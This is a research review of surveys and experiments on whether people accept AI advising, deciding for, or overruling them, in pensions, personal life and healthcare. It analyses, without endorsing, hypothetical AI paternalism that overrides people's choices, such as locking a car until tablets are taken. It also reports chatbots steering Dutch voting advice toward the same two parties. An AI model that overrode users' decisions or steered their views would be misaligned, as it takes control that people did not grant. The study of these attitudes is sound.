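These results suggest that if people value deciding in itself, an AI's decisions must improve on their own by enough to make up for the loss of control. In the shapes experiment, an algorithm had to be worth 63 per cent more than the participant's own choice. That figure comes from a £10 game, so it is not a guide to decisions about pensions or medical treatment. People might require a much larger improvement before giving up a decision they regard as part of who they are, while the value they place on control might be trivial compared with the harm of running out of money in old age.

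The premium was also measured on decisions that people were free to keep. In an earlier experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss, Fehr and colleagues found that people in charge kept decisions even when delegating would have earned them more. Their main explanation was that people dislike being overruled and know that an agent may disregard their wishes. If that is right, overriding people does what makes them reluctant to delegate.

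Likewise, the 32 to 51 per cent who chose a model they could not adjust were free to refuse it, so fewer might accept it if it were imposed on them.

Dietvorst and colleagues came closest to testing this in their last main experiment, with 818 online participants. For the first ten forecasts, half had to use the model's numbers unchanged. The rest could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. People who had to use the model's numbers unchanged did at least as well as the others, and slightly better than those who could adjust freely, but they were clearly less satisfied with the process. They were only slightly less confident that it had performed well, a difference that could be due to chance, so their dissatisfaction probably had more to do with lacking control than with doubting the model.

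Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent now chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to. Being able to adjust the model seems to have made people more willing to use it without adjustments. However, the forced group had made no forecasts of their own and so had seen none of their own errors, which may have left them with a higher opinion of their own judgement. More than 80 per cent of every group, including those who had been forced to rely on the model, went on to use it in some way. They mostly wanted to combine it with their own judgement.

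This compulsion was mild, because at most a dollar in bonuses was at stake and the participants had made no forecasts for the model to override.

### Whether token control would be enough

A defender of benevolent AI paternalism could read the same experiments more hopefully. If an allowance of 2 percentiles wins nearly as much acceptance as one of 10, perhaps people only need to feel involved. In the pension example, the AI could set the saver's contribution at 10 per cent and let her move it by half a percentage point either way. She would have a say, but the contribution would stay close to the AI's choice. Polls in which Americans ask for more control over AI do not rule this out, because they do not establish how much control would satisfy people.

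The scheme would not have to rely on deception. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants type out a sentence describing the limit on their adjustments, so people who accepted a tiny allowance knew how small it was. In the last experiment, people limited to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

But the limits in these experiments barely constrained participants. People who could move the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average, and those who could move them by up to 5 moved them by 2.61. They also wanted an accurate forecast, which the model was built to produce, and disagreed with it only about details. The saver, by contrast, wants to pay 4 per cent when the AI sets 10. An allowance of half a point would leave her five and a half points from her choice, and she would notice the difference every month. Token control may satisfy someone who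 broadly agrees with the AI, but people override it only when they disagree.

The participants allowed the smallest corrections could also reject the model outright and use their own forecasts. The experiments therefore show that a right to make small corrections makes people more willing to accept an algorithm they are free to refuse. To test whether it could replace the right to refuse, researchers would have to remove that right and vary only the size of the corrections allowed. Limits below 2 percentiles might not have the same effect, as Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested none that small.

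Someone other than the person affected can also hold the power to correct a decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediation by a person with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output, and notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes it as a safeguard against fully automated decisions. Someone who could move the output only half a point either way would have little authority under that definition. A pension official could have full power to correct the AI while the saver had none. The adjustment experiments gave control to the person whose money was at stake, so they don't show whether an official's power would reassure the saver as much as her own.

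### People who would rather not choose

Averages also obscure the people who would rather not decide. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) measured how much people value making their own choice when it brings them no practical advantage. A majority preferred to choose, but a substantial minority preferred not to. An AI that took over decisions could be a relief to that minority even if it decided no better than they did.

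Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choice to fall, and perhaps turn negative, when choosing is unpleasant or people do not want to be responsible for the outcome. They did not find this in their own experiment, where people were just as reluctant to give up the decision when they could only lose money. But the participants were only picking shapes, and someone deciding whether to continue a parent's medical treatment may feel very differently about having the choice.

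All this supports letting people delegate decisions to an AI much more than it supports letting the AI override them. If the saver hates thinking about pensions, she can let the AI set her rate and keep the right to change it. An optional service would give the minority what they want without imposing anything on the majority. Compulsion would offer the minority something more only if they also wanted to be protected from changing their minds later, or found even choosing to delegate burdensome.

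The size of this minority probably varies by country. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz surveyed large samples of the general population in nine countries. The preference for making one's own choices was widespread, but its strength differed starkly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity. The differences between countries seemed to follow power distance (the degree to which a society accepts unequal authority) rather than individualism. With only nine countries, that pattern is tentative, but it suggests that an AI with authority over personal choices could meet much less resistance in some societies than in the Western samples used in most of these experiments.

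## Which personal decisions people would hand to AI

The experiments on control mostly involved forecasts and coloured shapes, but pollsters have asked about subjects that people care about more, such as faith, love, money and work. Large majorities of Americans reject AI in some of these areas, even where it would only give advice. Some people still ask chatbots about these subjects, and a few follow the answers very closely.

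### What people tell pollsters

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of a probability sample of 5,023 American adults, conducted in June 2025. Respondents said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas. The table shows seven of these areas and omits people who were unsure or did not answer.

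| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

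Seventy per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for financial crimes, and the same share accepted one in searching for benefit fraud, but 60 per cent saw no role for it in governing the country.

Sixty-one per cent accepted AI for identifying suspects and only 11 per cent for advice on faith, even though a wrongly identified suspect may be unable to avoid arrest and a believer can ignore bad advice. The harm an AI could do therefore does not explain this ranking, which fits better with the finding by Qin and colleagues that people prefer humans where personal circumstances seem to matter.

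The question was about AI's place in society, so the 73 per cent would not necessarily refuse such advice themselves. An atheist might see no role for AI because he thinks nobody should advise people about God, while a churchgoer might object to chatbots as spiritual advisers but still ask one to explain a psalm.

Some answers varied widely by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85 per cent accepted a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52 per cent of those with a high school diploma or less. But majorities at every education level saw no role for it in judging whether two people could fall in love.

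In a poll by Kennedy and colleagues, 73 per cent of people would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks and activities, but only 13 per cent would let it assist them a lot. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 per cent in 2024, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. "Control" could mean many things here, from switching off an AI feature on a phone to objecting when an employer screens applications by computer. Presumably few of these people want an AI that could overrule them, but the poll did not include a question about this.

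Some people might object to handing decisions to AI even if it made excellent ones. Forty per cent expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, and 19 per cent expected it to make them better. About half were extremely or very concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own. More reliable AI could strengthen this worry, because people would have less reason to practise deciding for themselves.

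CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a March 2026 YouGov survey that asked 2,500 American adults what they would be comfortable having AI do for them. They tended to be comfortable with proofreading and online searches, and less comfortable with AI diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age. Tax returns are routine and not very personal, so the discomfort there probably comes from the consequences of a mistake. People seem to have at least two separate reasons for keeping AI out of a decision, either because it is too personal or because too much could go wrong.

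Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 American adults by telephone in March. Eighty per cent said they would not take a job in which an AI program was their immediate boss and decided their tasks and working hours, while 15 per cent would. Among Generation Z, whom the pollsters define as people born from 1997 to 2008, 82 per cent would not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

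Most employees already have a boss who can set their schedule against their wishes, so replacing that boss with an AI supervisor would take no formal power away from them. Four in five still objected. They may have expected to lose something informal, such as the chance to explain that a child is ill and ask for a different shift. The question did not mention pay, appeals or the quality of the AI's decisions, so we can't tell whether better terms would change people's minds. But in the same poll, most people wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate.

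### The moral objection

People may also think that a machine has no right to make certain decisions, however well it makes them. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested this in nine studies of decisions about driving, parole, medicine and war. It counted people as averse if they found a machine's moral decisions less acceptable than a human's. This definition is broader than that of algorithm aversion, which requires the machine to do at least as well as the human.

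In the first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that this decision-maker was appropriate, that it should make the decisions, and that it should be forbidden from making them. On a combined acceptance scale from 1 to 5, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80 (d = −1.60).

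That gap is more than three times the −0.50 that Qin and colleagues found for tasks where people prefer humans. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the human-driver group would have given a rating above the program group's average. However, participants were lukewarm about the program, giving it an average of 2.80, just below the middle of the scale. Much of the gap comes from the almost complete acceptance of human drivers.

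Bigman and Gray suggest that people think moral decisions require a full human mind, one that can both reason and feel. In their data, the belief that machines cannot fully do either partly explained, statistically, people's aversion to machines making these decisions. Even when people knew that a decision had turned out well, they found it less appropriate for a machine to have made it than for a person, so the aversion cannot come only from expecting worse results.

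The researchers then tried three ways to make machines more acceptable. Limiting the machine to advice, with a human making the final decision, reduced the aversion. Presenting the machine as more expert also helped, but only when the description made its advantage very obvious. Presenting it as more able to feel did not help. If a lack of feeling were an important cause of the aversion, this should have reduced it, so the result is some evidence against the theory. However, participants may not have believed that a machine could feel.

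These decisions concerned other people's lives, such as whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. How much someone saves for old age is not a moral dilemma of that kind, but it may come closer to one if an AI overrules her, because the AI is then judging what is good for another person and whether to force it on her.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, which roughly means readier to judge actions by their total consequences. Participants also distrusted utilitarian advisers, so an AI that defended its decisions by pointing to their overall benefits might lose trust by doing so.

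### Predicting what people find acceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to predict moral judgements over a much wider range of cases. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, half personal and half organisational. The 589 participants matched the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each rated 12 randomly chosen items, so about 70 people judged each one.

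Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied to an item: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Later they rated how acceptable the item was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table gives the average rating for some personal decisions and the share of participants who ticked each of three qualities.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural |
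|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who you should vote for | 2.11 | 67% | 20% | 41% |
| Deciding which friends to keep | 2.21 | 64% | 11% | 80% |
| Finding and selecting a romantic partner, relying on AI alone | 2.65 | 75% | 26% | 61% |
| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 73% |
| Choosing your career path and major life decisions | 3.29 | 74% | 26% | 40% |
| Buying and selling stocks and other financial decisions on your behalf | 4.00 | 78% | 42% | 11% |
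| Managing personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 7% |
| Deciding where to live and which home to buy | 4.36 | 60% | 51% | 21% |

Risk hardly distinguishes the top of this table from the bottom. More people thought it risky to let AI manage their money than to let it choose their friends, but they found the money far more acceptable. The researchers' equation for personal uses shows why. Each quality enters as the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1:

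acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.59 × unnatural − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.04 × risky − 0.11 × reduces accountability

The equation predicts 4.11 for managing finances, close to the actual 4.25, and 1.81 for choosing friends, against an actual 2.21. Most of the difference between the two decisions comes from the benefit people see in financial help and how unnatural they find it to let software choose their friends. The equation overestimates the rating for voting, predicting 2.63 when people gave 2.11. This could be chance, since each item had so few raters, or people may feel that citizens have a duty to make up their own minds, which none of the five qualities captures.

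To test the fit, the researchers predicted the average rating of each of the 100 items with an equation estimated from the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variance in acceptability, compared with 69.6 per cent for predictions based only on risk and benefit. The first figure is probably inflated, because someone who already dislikes a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. In a stricter test, the researchers measured each quality separately among people who found the item acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, and gave both groups equal weight. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variance. They also predict the public's average opinion much better than any one person's, since differences between items accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variance in individual ratings.

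People can find a use of AI acceptable without wanting it for themselves. Respondents to the CBS poll were uncomfortable with AI handling their finances, while those surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues rated this as slightly acceptable. The same person could hold both views if she would not hand over her own accounts but saw nothing wrong with her neighbour doing so. Every personal use in the table is voluntary, so the ratings concern advice or delegation.

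Two other results are more relevant to an AI that overrules people. Participants rated following AI advice "even when its reasoning is too complex for any human to understand" at only 3.06, and some decisions by an AI that knew better than people might fit that description. Reduced accountability clearly lowered the ratings of organisational uses (a coefficient of −0.99) but made almost no difference to those of personal uses (−0.11). A person who delegates her own decision answers mainly to herself. If an AI overruled her, somebody else would have to answer for what it did, so that would be more like an organisational use.

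### What people ask chatbots

In the same survey, letting AI decide one's vote was among the least acceptable personal uses. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), from AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, covers the smaller step of asking for voting advice. Of 1,220 people, 10 per cent were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13 per cent said they might, and 77 per cent said it was unlikely. The share likely to ask was 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 6 per cent among those aged 55 and over.

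These answers are people's predictions of their own behaviour, and AlgoSoc suspects that some were embarrassed to admit an interest. Even advice from chatbots could influence votes considerably. When the Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots, they named one of the same two parties as the best match in more than 56 per cent of cases, whatever the user's views.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 15 per cent of Americans said they had used AI tools for personal advice, 20 per cent for medical advice and 5 per cent for companionship. Since 27 per cent had never used AI tools, about a fifth of users had sought personal advice. These figures do not distinguish people who tried it once from regular users, and the poll did not cover whether people followed the advice. Only 21 per cent of respondents thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, so many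 of those who ask may treat the answer as one opinion among several.

Chat records show more of what happens after someone asks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential", with the word "potential" included because a transcript rarely reveals a user's own values.

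A Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale. For value judgements and actions, the levels above "none" were roughly as follows.

| Level | Value judgements | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | The user asks for input, sometimes on minor decisions |
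| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, even though "mild" roughly means asking for an opinion and "moderate" roughly means deferring to one.

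Severe cases of handing over value judgements made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, as did severe cases of handing over actions. Moderate cases were more common. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for handing over value judgements and 13,172 with the same potential for actions. If those were all the cases in the sample, they made up about 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of it. The rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations.

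Claude users who handed over value judgements nearly always asked for them, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer. They asked mainly about people in their lives, their own behaviour and whether a relationship could work. The last topic is close to matchmaking, where two thirds of Americans see no role for AI. The poll and the chat records need not conflict, because Claude's users are not a cross-section of Americans and the 19 per cent who do see a role could easily account for all of these conversations.

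### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall, whether they involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users gave well below average ratings to conversations that showed signs they had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that was not authentically their own. This is partly circular, because one of the main signs was that the user expressed regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then complained that it did not sound like them. Users who had apparently come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was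 false.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the high ratings. Users may like a response in the moment but regret it later, or there may be "a robust human desire to defer". The second explanation would support benevolent AI paternalism, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Someone who asks Claude whether she was wrong may rate a clear answer highly simply because it answered her question. She didn't see an alternative reply that helped her reach her own view, so her rating doesn't show which she would prefer. People who rate conversations may also be unrepresentative of users.

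### Advice or delegation

Almost all of this is formally advice. Claude could draft a message ending a relationship, but the user had to send it. Yet a user who asks what to write at every step and sends each reply unchanged has left nearly all of the deciding to Claude. On the measure Logg and colleagues used, she gives the advice a weight of 1, more than twice the average their participants gave an algorithm's advice. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations for how deferential the users were.

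What the user hands over also matters. Someone who has decided to leave her partner and asks Claude for the wording has delegated only the means. If she asks whether to leave and follows Claude's recommendation, she has in effect delegated the decision. The researchers found both patterns, though complete scripts were more common. It is harder to classify a case where Claude calls her partner "toxic" and she leaves because of it, since she made the decision but relied on the AI's judgement. The transcripts seldom show which of these happened, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation and could not see whether she waited a week or talked to her sister before acting.

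A very small number of users went further and treated Claude as an authority over them. They asked permission for ordinary decisions, told it that it knew better than they did, or addressed it as "Master". The researchers analysed 539 conversations of this type, although some involved role-play and in others the user demanded obedience from Claude. These conversations are the closest the chat records come to a wish for override. But these users were still only delegating, because they had chosen the arrangement and could end it by closing the window.

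## Acceptance of AI overruling choices about health

Patients leave many decisions to doctors, but doctors normally need a patient's consent before treatment. An AI could take over decisions that doctors now make, such as how to interpret a shadow on a scan, or decisions that patients now make, such as whether to have a tumour removed. Recent polls on AI in healthcare mostly concern doctors' decisions, so they are evidence about attitudes to AI replacing doctors more than to AI overruling patients.

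### Resistance to a computer in the doctor's place

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments on how people respond when a computer provides their care instead of a person. People were less likely to use the automated care, in both real and hypothetical choices. They resisted it whether they judged a single provider or compared two side by side.

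In one experiment, Longoni and colleagues found that people had lower reservation prices for automated care than for human care. A reservation price is the most a person would pay for a service. In a hypothetical case, if a woman would pay up to $50 for a check-up by a doctor and up to $40 for an equally accurate one by a computer, having a human is worth $10 to her. People tend to overstate what they would pay, but if they overstate both prices by the same proportion, the computer's price is still lower.

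Longoni and colleagues propose that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", a worry that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people who saw themselves as more unique resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

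Each of these exceptions bears on whether people would accept AI overruling their choices. If people resist medical AI for themselves but not for others, a survey about "patients" could overstate how much authority respondents would accept over their own care. Personalisation might make an AI that overrules people more acceptable, since it could draw on a patient's detailed history. But it would still set aside what she says she wants, and she may regard her wishes as the most personal thing about her. The exception for AI that only supports a decision doesn't extend to overruling, because such an AI leaves the choice with the person.

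Critics reanalysed the data and argued that people preferred the human provider only when both providers had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI did better, they clearly preferred it. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In a compensatory decision, strengths can make up for weaknesses, so lower cost or better performance can outweigh people's resistance to an automated provider.

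In the invented example, if each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $2 to the woman, she will choose the computer over an equally priced doctor once it is more than five points more accurate:

extra accuracy needed = $10 / $2 per point = 5 points

A computer may need a larger lead in accuracy than this, because Longoni and colleagues also found that resistance to AI made people less sensitive to differences in performance. If a person values each extra point of the computer's accuracy at only $1, the computer has to be more than ten points better.

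So the experiments don't rule out that patients would accept a sufficiently good AI, at least as a provider they can choose. It is less clear that they would make the same trade-off if the AI could overrule them. Someone may accept a $10 discount for being treated by a machine and still think that no discount or gain in accuracy would justify treating her against her will.

### When the AI is known to be more accurate

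In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one per cent said they would rely on AI and a human together, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone. Support for AI alone was no higher than 5 per cent in any group by party, sex, education, generation or household income.

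The Quinnipiac result seems to conflict with the finding that people prefer an AI they know to be better, probably mainly because the studies offered different choices. In the reanalysed experiments people chose between a human and an AI, whereas Quinnipiac also let them choose both. Someone who would pick the AI if forced to choose could still prefer the combination, which seems to offer the AI's accuracy and a doctor who can explain the result. Quinnipiac's question also did not mention any extra cost or delay from involving a human.

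Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the result to a lack of trust in AI. That is one possibility, but even someone convinced that the AI was better on average might want a second reader to catch its occasional mistakes. However, a doctor who sometimes rejects correct findings could make the reading less accurate. The poll cannot show how many people would still want the doctor in that case, because the question did not cover disagreements between the doctor and the AI.

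Outside such hypothetical questions, many people doubt that medical AI is better. Medical Economics (2026), a trade publication, reports that only 17 per cent of Americans in nationally representative research trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found the public split on whether using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better health (37 per cent) or worse (36 per cent). People who expect worse health have reason to object to giving AI more authority, and objecting for that reason is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

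Medical AI is not clearly becoming more popular, although the meta-analyses of experiments found aversion weakening over time. Pew's overall figures have barely changed since 2022, but the age groups have moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 expecting worse health from AI rose from 29 to 45 per cent, while the share of those aged 65 and over expecting better health rose from 34 to 42 per cent. In a poll of 1,007 American adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42 per cent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. These polls measure opinions of AI in healthcare, while many of the experiments compare an AI with a human at one task, so people could be rating AI as more competent and still want less of it in hospitals.

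### A doctor who can overrule the AI

Pew Research Center also asked whether people were open to AI doing each of eight tasks on its own, with a final human review, or not at all. The table leaves out those who were unsure or did not answer.

| Task | AI on its own | AI with final human review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
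| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

Half of Americans are open to AI making a diagnosis in some form, but only about one in seventeen of them would let it do so without review. Among those open to AI handling scheduling, two in five would allow it without review. People seem to want review most where a mistake could harm the patient. They were also warier when asked about their own doctor. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable.

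*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a survey of 5,330 American adults by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. Fifty-six per cent would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9 per cent wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. For two tasks, the survey also included an arrangement in which the doctor decides with some help from AI.

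| Task | Doctor decides with AI help | AI decides, doctor can override | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing X-rays or MRI scans | 52% | 53% | 13% |
| Deciding on medication | 45% | 49% | 11% |

The shares for scans add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could say they were comfortable with more than one arrangement. This may be why 13 per cent accepted AI reviewing images without a doctor in this survey, compared with 6 per cent in Pew's, where people who preferred human review would have chosen that instead.

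People were at least as comfortable with an AI that decides, subject to a doctor's veto, as with a doctor who decides with an AI's help. They object to losing the doctor's veto. In the forecasting experiments, participants could correct the model themselves. Here the doctor holds that right, and more than half of Americans are comfortable with that. This suggests that people do not always need to be able to correct an AI themselves, and may trust a doctor to do it for them.

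Respondents' comfort with AI decisions that a doctor can veto does not show that they would accept an AI overruling a patient. A respondent could agree that AI should choose her prescription, subject to her doctor's approval, while assuming that she could still refuse to take it.

A majority of Americans would also like more say in whether AI is used in their care, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). In Britain, 58 to 63 per cent of the public think patients should be told in advance and given a chance to opt out, across four possible uses of AI in the National Health Service (NHS). These include a tool that suggests diagnoses to professionals and one that decides a patient's place in the queue for treatment. The British figures come from King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), which draws on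 a March survey of 2,093 adults from an online panel.

About a third of respondents chose an answer that gave patients no way to opt out of a given use. Some of them wanted patients to be told about it, and others thought even this was unnecessary. That is substantial support for using AI on patients who might object, but three of the four tools only help professionals or write up notes. The queue tool has more power because it can delay patients who want to be seen now. The delay is meant to help sicker patients, so accepting the tool does not mean accepting paternalism.

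### When the AI and the doctor disagree

King's College London also asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with the respondent's doctor about a diagnosis.

| What respondents wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| A second doctor reviews the diagnosis before any decision | 55% |
| My doctor has the final decision | 26% |
| I hear about the disagreement and decide myself | 9% |
| The AI's advice prevails if evidence shows it is more accurate than doctors in this type of case | 7% |

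This question comes closer to a conflict of authority than Quinnipiac's, because respondents have to say whose view should win. Even with evidence that the AI is more accurate, only 7 per cent chose to follow it. The majority took the AI's objection seriously enough to want a second doctor to look at the case.

Only 9 per cent wanted to settle the diagnosis themselves. This is weak evidence that people would accept being overruled on choices about their health, because a diagnosis is a factual matter on which patients know they lack expertise. Patients who let doctors determine whether they have cancer may still insist on deciding whether to have chemotherapy.

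Respondents to the same survey were more accepting of AI's authority when no doctor contradicted it. Asked when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, 27 per cent ticked minor or non-urgent conditions and 16 per cent ticked cases where it would greatly reduce waiting times. Another answer, once AI had been proven as accurate as professionals, was ticked by 23 per cent, and 23 per cent ticked once it had been proven more accurate. Anyone who accepts an equally accurate AI should also accept a more accurate one, but respondents may have ticked only the answer that seemed to fit best. The share who would accept unreviewed decisions from AI proven at least as accurate as professionals is therefore between 23 per cent, if the same people ticked both answers, and 46 per cent, if nobody did.

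Both ends of that range are far above the 9 per cent in the Gallup survey, but the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. King's College London asked people to name acceptable circumstances and suggested favourable ones, including proof of accuracy. Thirty-six per cent still said that a professional must always review the AI's decisions.

Only 21 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 insisted on review in all circumstances, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet the youngest group was also the most opposed to using AI in clinical decisions at all (49 per cent, against 36 per cent of the oldest). Young people may dislike medical AI in general but accept it in specific cases. Careless clicking by young respondents could also help explain the mismatch, because ticking any of the listed circumstances would count as accepting unreviewed AI. Both explanations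 are tentative because the youngest group had only 222 people.

Support for medical AI also depends partly on how people picture the human alternative. King's College London asked half the sample to compare an AI with "a doctor" and the other half to compare the same AI with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". For predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke, 58 per cent of the first group trusted the doctor more, compared with 45 per cent of the second. In the first group, trust in the doctor was highest for psychological therapy, with 78 per cent trusting the doctor more and 5 per cent the AI.

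People are less cautious in practice than their answers about hospitals suggest. Fifteen per cent of the British public had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a general practitioner or another NHS service. Of the 866 respondents who had used chatbots for health or wellbeing, 21 per cent had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. A quarter had turned to AI because they were waiting too long for the NHS. These people chose to use AI in place of a doctor and could still book an appointment. Their behaviour shows at most that they will delegate health decisions to AI, not that they would accept being overruled by it, and some of it reflects a shortage of appointments more than a liking for AI.

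When asked whom they would hold most responsible if AI-assisted image reading missed a problem, 34 per cent of British respondents named the professional using the AI, 24 per cent named the hospital or NHS trust that introduced it, and 6 per cent named the company that developed it. It would make little sense to blame a professional whom the AI could overrule, so an AI with that power would need different rules about who is accountable, and the public's view of it could depend on those rules.

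### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

If a patient is unable to choose, an AI could decide for her without overruling her. Suppose a woman is unconscious after a severe stroke and has left no instructions. Doctors need to know whether to keep her on a ventilator, and they usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. Under this standard, called substituted judgement, the relative tries to make the decision she would have made, even if he would choose differently for himself.

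Relatives can guess wrong about what a patient would choose, and some patients have no relatives, so bioethicists have proposed software that would predict the choice. A simple version would use a survey asking many people which treatments they would want in various conditions. A statistical model would relate their answers to characteristics such as age, religion and state of health, and estimate how likely someone like the patient would be to refuse the ventilator. A more personal version would learn from the patient's own writing and earlier medical decisions.

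A personalized predictor might meet less resistance, because a prediction based on people of the same age and religion raises the worry about uniqueness neglect that Longoni and colleagues describe. They also found that resistance vanished when the care was for someone else, which suggests that relatives could be more willing to use a predictor than patients are to have it used on them. This is conjecture, since their experiments did not involve incapacitated patients.

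The predictor could inform the relative, decide only when there is no relative, or prevail when the two disagree. Even in the last case, the AI would be overruling the patient's son and not the patient herself. If the prediction is right, her own values determine what happens. The AI might recommend removing her ventilator even though her doctors thought she would have a good life with it, whereas a system that aimed at her welfare regardless of her wishes would recommend keeping it.

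Substituted judgement is not paternalism, because it tries to carry out the patient's will when she cannot express it. A wrong prediction may lead to treatment she would have refused, which is a serious error but not a paternalistic one. The AI would be paternalistic if its designers instructed it to keep patients alive even when it predicted that they would refuse treatment. It would also be paternalistic if it overrode a patient's written instructions for her own good.

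A respondent could give an AI's prediction of her wishes more weight than her own children's views because she wants those wishes followed. She could also reject any AI that would override them. Even strong support for such predictors should therefore not count as support for AI that overrides people's choices for their own good.

### Treatment against the patient's wishes

An AI overrules a patient in the full sense only if the patient is able to decide and has decided. For example, a man with high blood pressure might stop taking his tablets because they make him dizzy, understanding that this raises his risk of a stroke. An AI that reminds him to take them, or reorders them unless he cancels, is nudging him. It overrules him only if it can make him take the tablets or penalise him for refusing, for instance by locking his car until he has swallowed them.

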